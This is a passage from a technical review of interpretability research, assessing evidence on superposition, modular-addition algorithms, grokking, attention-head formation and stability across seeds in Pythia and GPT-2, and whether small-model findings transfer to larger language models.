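The ratio is 1 if all keys are equally long and $n$ if only one key has nonzero length. At a context of 256 tokens, the family averages ranged only from 1.37 in Pythia to 1.74 in GPT-2. The mean over 5,888 sets of keys was 1.5, and 99.8% of the values were at most 5. The largest, 26, came from one head of OPT-350M.

Lee also reports that models with random weights have a ratio of about 1.5, so the six developers' training runs preserved this regularity rather than arriving at it independently. Keys start out similar in length because normalization makes the inputs to the key matrix similar in length and a random matrix doesn't favour any position. That training preserves this is still a finding, since it could have made some keys much longer than others, and nobody has derived from the training process why it doesn't.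 It is a reason to expect similar values in a new family that normalizes its activations in the same way, but those values would be little evidence of what the family has learned.

From the even key lengths, Lee derives a further claim about the main patterns in the centred scores, the singular vectors of the matrix. They should spread over many positions instead of concentrating on a few. The measure of concentration is $n\sum_j v_j^4$ for a pattern $v$ of unit length, which is 1 if the pattern is perfectly even and $n$ if it sits on one position. Lee's bound on this quantity falls to zero as the text gets longer. That is impossible, because the quantity can't be less than 1. The proof divides by $n$ once too often, and the corrected bound is

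$$\mu_K\,d_{\text{head}}^2\,\kappa^4,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the key matrix. For GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, with $\mu_K=1.5$, 64 dimensions per head and Lee's median $\kappa$ of 24, this is about 2 billion. The quantity can't exceed 1,024 in any case, so the theorem doesn't explain the measurements.

The measured values lay between 2.85 and 3.63. A random vector gives 3, so trained models are close to chance here, as they were with the key lengths. Lee also reports that in three of the models, 20 patterns account for 98% of the variation in the centred scores at 256 tokens, although the algebra allows about 64. Training may be responsible for this concentration, but the agreement across models can't be credited to training without a figure for untrained models, which Lee doesn't give.

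## Evidence from small models trained to test a theory

Theorists can simplify the transformer until they can solve its equations, and they can also simplify the task. To do the latter, they choose a task whose structure they know completely, train a small network on it, and check whether training produces the predicted mechanism. Von Oswald and colleagues did this by training a linear-attention layer on regression problems.

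With small models, researchers know the true features and can often test every possible input. They can also train hundreds of networks and change one condition at a time. These experiments can therefore show that training can produce a mechanism, and can isolate a cause. Researchers need to test separately whether a language model uses the same mechanism, because training on text may not favor it and a larger network can learn other solutions.

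### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their artificial data have $n$ features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover them with the same matrix:

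$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the $m$ most important features. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. A network with 20 features and 5 dimensions still kept only five features when all 20 were always active, but it stored more of them, in overlapping directions, as they became active less often.

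An example with two features and one dimension shows why. If $W=(1,-1)$, the first feature alone gives $h=1$ and the output $(1,0)$, because the ReLU changes the $-1$ in the second position to zero. The second feature alone is likewise recovered correctly. The output is wrong only when both features are active, because they partly cancel. If each is active with probability $p$ and both are equally important, the expected error is $p^2/3$. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives an expected error of $p/3-p^2/4$. Superposition therefore has the lower error of the two when $p$ is below $4/7$.

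Elhage and colleagues made such comparisons for a few hand-picked solutions, and the trained networks switched between those solutions roughly where the calculation predicted. The theory was still incomplete. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes Tom McGrath's exact calculation for two features, which revealed another regime. When both features are important and often active, their weights can point in the same direction, even though the features are independent.

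The most striking results concerned geometry. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to unit length. In an equilateral triangle, each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself and $-\frac12$ with the other two, so $D_i=1/(1+\frac14+\frac14)=\frac23$. The measured values clustered at such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. If all features have equal importance and unit length, reducing their interference is much like spacing points evenly on a sphere, which explains the regular shapes.

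Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. In their own experiments, five features formed a pentagon, but when one was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. According to the survey, Scherlis and colleagues found one large block of overlapping features when they used a quadratic model, and Prieto and colleagues found clusters and cycles when features were correlated. Features of real text differ in frequency and are often correlated, so there is little reason to look for pentagons in a language model. The trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference is more likely to transfer.

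Superposition also isn't the only explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found such neurons in networks with enough dimensions for every feature. Several features had started on the same neuron because of the random initial weights, and training kept them there. Such neurons are therefore weak evidence that a new model has too few dimensions for its features.

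### A predicted exponent and four model families

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as its residual stream gets wider. They made the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^\alpha$ and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

With weak superposition, the network drops the rarer features, and the loss is the total frequency of what it dropped. For $\alpha>1$ this falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, so the exponent depends on the data. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. For $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

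$$\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. The loss should then fall as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions. Toy models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different distributions. When frequencies fell steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, the exponent rose to roughly $2(\alpha-1)$. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but didn't derive it rigorously.

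For the test on language models, they treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. They measured the loss of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}}+L_0.$$

The fit used the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for all models and a separate $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of family and text, for a total of 18 fitted parameters. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

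Both values are below 1 by about twice the stated uncertainty, but the test could still distinguish strong from weak superposition. Token frequencies in text have an $\alpha$ close to 1, for which weak superposition would give an exponent near zero. Within this theory, the data therefore clearly favour strong superposition.

These results don't show that overlaps cause the loss. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model by Song and colleagues that also predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. In that model, the loss falls because many parameters perform the same noisy function and their errors average out. Depth also increases with width in the families tested. The number of parameters grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$ and is roughly proportional to $m^2$ times the number of layers, so a model twice as wide has about 40% more layers. Liu and colleagues handle this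 by assuming that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Training models of several widths at one fixed depth would test the width prediction directly.

The other evidence from the unembedding vectors is weaker. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, although the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. Random vectors would show the same decline, so an untrained model would pass this check too. The criterion for strong superposition was that every token has a nonzero vector and tokens far outnumber dimensions, which is true of almost any language model. It also covers only tokens at the output, not concepts in the middle layers. Finally, the toy models needed a training term that pushed short vectors towards unit length to reach strong superposition, and it is unexplained why language models don't need one.

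Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory predicts the improvement from more training data using two statistics of the text: how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Its predictions have no free parameters and closely matched the results of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on two datasets. This doesn't contradict the prediction about width, because the two theories describe different limits on performance. But a theory that calculates an exponent from measured properties of the text gives more specific predictions for a new dataset than one that predicts an exponent of about 1 for most datasets.

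### The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so.

The network places each number $a$ on several circles, as $(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka)$ with $w_k=2\pi k/P$. Attention and the MLP then compute the position of the sum through identities such as

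$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb.$$

The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a logit that is a weighted sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over the circles. Every term is largest at the correct answer. With only one circle, the right answer would win by very little, because its cosine is 1 and two wrong answers get $\cos(2\pi/113)\approx0.998$. Those two wrong answers differ from circle to circle, so adding several circles widens the right answer's lead.

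The main network used five frequencies, $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The predicted formula, with one coefficient fitted for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. Together, these results are more complete evidence than most claims about language models have.

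### A second algorithm for the same task

A small change in the architecture led to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention weights, which prevent attention from multiplying its two inputs, and it learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

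The Pizza also puts numbers on circles, but it averages the two vectors instead of adding their angles. The average is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}2\right).$$

The Pizza algorithm averages the points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle. The direction of this average depends on $a + b$, up to a sign that the MLP removes with an operation like an absolute value. Its length depends on $a - b$. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the circle even though their sums differ, so the algorithm has to use other circles for such pairs.

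This gives two ways to tell the algorithms apart. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two input vectors, so the gradients of a logit with respect to each vector should be the same. Its logit for the correct answer should also depend on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is low when the logit depends on the difference.

| | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
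|---|---|---|
| Logit for answer $c$ from one circle | $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ | $\lvert\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\rvert\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ |
| Similarity of the two gradients | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the embeddings would have found circles in both networks and concluded that they worked in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the wrong algorithm.

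Other networks switched sharply between the algorithms as their width and attention strength changed. Some ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned solutions without circles. If such small changes in width and attention strength can replace the algorithm in a one-layer network, an algorithm found in one model family may not carry over to another with a different attention design.

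### Which parts recur across networks and tasks

Chughtai and colleagues generalized the Fourier algorithm to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. In their account, the network represents each element by a matrix, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the account reduces to the Clock. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks trained from different seeds learned different ones. The general method recurred, as weak universality predicts, but nobody could tell in advance which matrices a network would use.

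*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It studies two-layer networks without attention and attributes their Fourier features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network come to dominate during training because they happened to start with favourable weights. If the same thing happens in transformers, the random seed partly determines which frequencies appear, and a theory can predict only that some will.

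Even the general method is in dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work found no similarities across group tasks, and found different circuits for modular addition alone when hyperparameters changed. One-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the known solutions. Describing algorithms more abstractly makes it easier to find the same one everywhere, but it also leaves fewer details that could turn out to be wrong in a new network.

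Language models have to do ordinary addition, where 8 + 6 must give 14 instead of wrapping around to a smaller number, so a circle isn't enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a number spiral in three model families that could solve this problem, since it represents a number's size as well as its place on a circle. They proposed that these models add with a version of the Clock. The resemblance to the small networks is encouraging, but the spiral alone can't show which algorithm the models use, because both the Clock and the Pizza begin with circles. Evidence for the Clock has to come from how the models combine the two numbers.

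### Grokking and pretraining

The modular addition networks also show grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. Nanda and colleagues tracked two losses, one with only the key frequencies kept and one with only those frequencies removed. Both changed smoothly before accuracy on new examples jumped. The network first memorized its examples, then built the Fourier mechanism while still relying on the memorized solution. Accuracy on new examples jumped when weight decay removed that solution.

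Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that is more efficient under weight decay. Working in the same setting, Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it continues training on too little data.

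Barez and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no study had shown the quantitative results on grokking to transfer directly to large-scale pretraining, because dataset size, weight decay and repetition all differ. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,800 sums for 40,000 passes, with strong weight decay. The model generalized after about 10,000 passes, and it didn't generalize at all without regularization. Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a delay of thousands of passes has no obvious equivalent in their training.

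Some evidence from language models suggests that a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports. For example, Chen and colleagues found that masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, developed attention to syntax before they improved on a test of grammar. But in nearly all such studies, researchers identified the mechanism in the finished model and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, which is easier than recognizing it in advance.

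### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The training data fit two rules equally well, since every valid string satisfied both and every invalid string broke both. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The test used 1,000 strings such as "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

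The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer and one of three levels of weight decay. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 models from different starting weights and data orders. All were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but their answers differed on the new test strings. On these, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 of them with a single layer. Another 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the test strings. A further 12, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the test strings by their first symbol alone, though they didn't do this on strings like those in training. In some cases, changing only the random seed changed the share of answers that followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

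Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that track depth, the number of opening minus closing parentheses so far. In "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the −1 proves that the string isn't properly nested. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention from the final position separated negative from non-negative depths in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. No one-layer model had such a head. Among deeper models, those with at least one hierarchical head, identified on ordinary strings, were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. This also held among models with the same depth and weight decay, wherever their behaviour varied, so checking for these heads helped predict behaviour even when those hyperparameters were known.

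To test whether the heads produced the behaviour, the study replaced all attention with uniform attention. The effect depended on which kind of hierarchical head a model had on the test strings. Models whose heads always attended to negative depths followed the nesting rule less well after the change. Models whose heads attended to depths with the same sign as the final depth followed it better, even though the presence of these heads predicted rule-following just as well as the presence of the other kind.

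A possible reason is that the test strings all end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends to the non-negative depths and away from the negative one that proves the string invalid. Li and colleagues consider two explanations: the heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Making attention uniform also removes every other attention pattern, but switching off one head at a time had the same effects to a lesser degree.

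The result also depends on which strings researchers use to classify the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings attended to negative depths on the new ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, removing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. Someone who had seen only ordinary strings could have predicted the rule from the heads, but not that some heads would weaken it.

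A structure can thus predict a behaviour without causing it. The correlation is enough for a forecast if the new model comes from the same population as the models that established it. A different architecture or training set could produce the nesting rule without its by-product, the sign-matching heads, and the forecast would then fail. Changing a model's behaviour requires knowing what causes it. Strengthening the sign-matching heads because they accompany the nesting rule would probably make the models follow the rule less.

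Interventions have a similar limit. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is unimportant, unless researchers also try it on inputs that differ from the training data.

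## Evidence from one recipe at several seeds and sizes

In the experiments on parentheses, changing only the random seed could change which rule a model followed. Li and colleagues noticed this because their models were small enough to train many times. Developers train most language models once, so a mechanism found in one of them may be an accident of its starting weights. A new seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a training run, so a finding that doesn't hold under a new seed describes one trained model rather than the family. The spread of outcomes over many seeds can still be a fact about the family.

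### Pythia and its extra seeds

Most seed studies of language models use Pythia, which EleutherAI released for research on training. Its ten models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each one on the Pile for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total, and published 154 checkpoints per model. The original suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. A new seed changes both the starting weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences, so a difference between two runs can come from either.

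Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers. κ stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If four answers are equally common, a κ of 0.5 means two runs agree on 62.5% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. Internal differences between seeds may therefore accompany differences in behaviour.

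Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. A researcher with only one of those runs could not have known it was unusual.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott used the nine extra seeds at four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) to study heads that attend to the previous token. At 16 checkpoints, each model read sentences from a collection of English stories. The score of head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

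$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott followed the highest score of any head in each model.

That score began to rise steeply at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, at every size. One curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all runs. The trajectories of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average when the models were the same size and at 0.95 when they were different sizes. These correlations make the timing look more exact than it is, because any two curves that stay low and then rise between the same checkpoints correlate strongly. The last checkpoint before the typical onset was at 512 steps and the next was at 1,000, so the timing is known only to within a factor of about two.

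The heads' positions were less regular. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, so a researcher who predicted the exact layer from one seed would have been wrong about some of the others. Across sizes, the scores showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

In larger models, the score rose earlier and more steeply and peaked higher. The higher peak may come partly from taking the best head's score, since Pythia-410M has 384 heads to choose from and Pythia-14M has 24.

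All these results concern attention patterns, which alone don't show what a head does. Trott didn't remove any heads to see what changed, and so calls them "putative" previous-token heads.

### The timing of induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, regardless of model size. They never formed in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply information about the previous token.

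To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, a function normally performed by a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement in using earlier context that normally accompanies induction heads, and deeper models showed it earlier than they had without the change. This is stronger evidence than the shared timing alone because the researchers changed whether and when the improvement occurred by altering its supposed cause. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so the agreement on timing is coarse for those models.

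The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doesn't depend on model size, which fits the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. But under that formula the window does depend on the training recipe, so we shouldn't expect the same window in a family with a different batch size.

Even within Pythia, the date at which induction heads form depends on how formation is defined. The formula gives about 820 million tokens, but *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the heads emerged soon after 2 billion in most Pythia models. Part of the gap may arise because Aoyama and colleagues date the heads from when their score starts to rise, while Tigges and colleagues track the total strength of the heads within a circuit. The choice matters because the rise can be slow. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of training sequences with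 repeated word pairs, the start of the rise did not shift significantly, but the heads strengthened more slowly, so a definition that required a certain strength would have given a later date.

### The algorithm persisted while its heads changed

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits that perform four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They most closely analysed the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They estimated the importance of every connection between components and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with activations from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink.

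In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also replaced one another. The main one, head 9 of layer 5, lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 0 of layer 11 was gaining it. Performance on the tasks remained steady throughout.

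To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kind of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable in all sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits did differ slightly between sizes. Pythia-160M detected the repeated name without the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used, and larger models generally had larger circuits.

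The algorithm is therefore a better basis for prediction than the list of heads. But the study used one run per size, so it shows that the algorithm persists across training and model size without testing whether it persists across seeds. With a share of only 50%, heads that the three-step description omits may also contribute. The tasks also had to be easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may well show less agreement.

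Their results also show that a trend across model sizes may not hold for larger models. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the John-and-Mary task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. Trott's finding that larger models form previous-token heads earlier covers models only up to 410 million parameters, so that trend could also reverse at larger sizes.

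### Attention patterns over 50 retrainings

Nine seeds are few for measuring how much a head varies. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer configuration 50 times and each 12-layer configuration 5 times. They then gave all the models the same prompts and compared their attention matrices using cosine similarity. A head's stability is its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of each other run, averaged over those runs. This matching keeps the arbitrary numbering of heads from affecting the result.

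In an 8-layer model, the average stability of attention heads fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the final layer. The dip was larger in deeper models. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within the early and late layers resembled one another, while those in the middle were more distinct. The higher stability of the early and late layers may partly reflect this similarity, since a head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another run.

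Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but part of that fall comes from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention matrix has the same first row. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, their matrices agree only in that row, and their cosine similarity is $1/n$ for $n$ tokens. It falls from 0.2 at 5 tokens to 0.02 at 50, even though neither head's behavior has changed.

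Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version with a separate weight-decay step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable across seeds, while the models' predictions remained about equally good. How well a finding holds across seeds therefore depends on the training recipe, and a family trained differently may be more or less consistent across seeds than these models.

### Few neurons recur

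Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many individual MLP neurons recur across seeds. They ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, which shows how well neurons would match if individual neurons had no special role. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

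Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold, so the exact percentages mean little. Many universal neurons had an obvious role. For 18 of the 26 letters, for example, a neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. A follow-up study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints and that removing them significantly increased the loss.

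The models may represent the same features despite the low shares, because under superposition two models can spread the same feature over their neurons differently. Some statistics of whole layers did recur. From about the middle of the network, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens became more common, until neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

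### The autoencoder has a seed of its own

If features are spread over neurons, one could look for them with sparse autoencoders and compare the results across models, but those results may also depend on each autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's seed and kept the language model, data and data order fixed.

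Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, maximizing the average cosine similarity each time. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

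Some of the unshared features were meaningful, so a single autoencoder misses some meaningful features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its activity could be predicted well from a description of it. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries but rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders that use a penalty to keep features sparse than for the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features.

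None of this variation comes from the language model, which was the same throughout. Two models whose autoencoders share 40% of their features could therefore still be as similar as one model is to itself under this method. The method can also overstate similarity. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, had started all of them from the same seed, so agreement between those autoencoders may partly reflect their common starting point.

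### Do independently trained models differ by a rotation?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. If so, much of the apparent disagreement between seeds would come from reading the same features in the wrong coordinates. The idea is plausible because the residual stream has rotational symmetry.

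McCann studied a 104,000-parameter, two-layer model of nested brackets and nine seeds of Pythia-70M. He trained an autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the activations of another. In most layers of Pythia, the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then used a batch of activations to find the rotation $R$ that best aligned the two models. After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance.

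McCann also shows that $R$ looks like a random rotation. For any orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With $d=512$ the predicted distance from the identity matrix $I$ is 32.00, and the average over pairs of seeds and layers was 31.99. But the best-fitting rotation between two unrelated sets of random activations would also look random, so this match doesn't show that the models share anything.

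The recovered variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the bracket model, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance of noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98–99% for another seed's activations after rotation. Aligning the directions of greatest variance would therefore be nearly enough for a high score, even if the individual features didn't match.

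A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. The same autoencoder is used for both, so differences between autoencoder seeds don't affect the result. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between the two models' feature activations from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. Rotation accounts for part of the difference between model seeds, but McCann's summary that the models compute the same function "up to an orthogonal rotation" is stronger than these correlations support.

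Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the claim. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the nine seeds and found that their decoder vectors matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the activations differed by a random rotation, the decoder vectors should too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. The decoder vectors could still match this closely if the autoencoders shared a starting seed, as in Gemma Scope, and training moved the vectors only a little.

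McCann's steering tests applied vectors from one seed to others without rotating them. In Pythia, the vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in other seeds as in the original. This is a reason not to copy steering vectors between runs, but it doesn't show that rotating them first would help. The largest model tested has about 70 million parameters, and McCann leaves the question open for models above 10 billion. A rotation also can't relate residual streams of different widths, so the claim would need a different form for most comparisons between sizes or families.

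### Many runs of one family

Across these studies, the properties that repeat are mostly those that don't refer to a particular component: roughly when a kind of head forms, the steps of a simple algorithm, and the proportions of neuron types at different depths. Models differ in which head does a job, the exact layer it is in, most individual neurons, and the coordinates of the residual stream. For autoencoder features, researchers first have to determine how much of the variation comes from the autoencoder.

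These regularities come mainly from Pythia and GPT-2. All Pythia models share their training text, batch size and basic architecture, so any of these could be responsible for what they have in common. More seeds can't settle this. Suppose a quantity varies between families with variance $\sigma_F^2$ and between seeds of one family with variance $\sigma_S^2$. If one uses the mean of $n$ runs from one family to predict a single run from another, the expected squared error is

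$$2\sigma_F^2+\sigma_S^2\left(1+\frac1n\right),$$

assuming that families and seeds vary independently. Extra seeds reduce only the $1/n$ term.

The few comparisons available suggest that $\sigma_F^2$ is not negligible. In the original GPT-2 circuit for the John-and-Mary task, copy-suppression heads lowered the probability of the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help with the task in Pythia. The share of universal neurons was also more than three times as high in GPT-2 small as in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. One cannot estimate $\sigma_F^2$ from a single family, no matter how many times its models are retrained.

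## Small-model predictions compared with larger models

Researchers can retrain and dissect small models, but they usually want to know about larger ones. Several predictions based on small models can now be compared with evidence from larger or later models. We chose the cases below because someone later checked them in detail, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail.

### Induction heads as the main source of in-context learning

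When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, in-context learning fell sharply. They concluded that induction heads were the main source of in-context learning in those models, and proposed that the same might be true of large transformers.

The proposal in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" requires induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The paper gives examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head scored 0.85 on prefix matching with random tokens and also attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another directed about 65% of its attention to examples of the right category in an invented sorting task. For large models, though, the paper has only correlations and examples like these, with no ablations. It extrapolates from small models to large ones because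 every measurement looked alike across sizes, with no visible point at which the mechanism might have changed. It also notes that other kinds of head might form in larger models during the same early phase of training.

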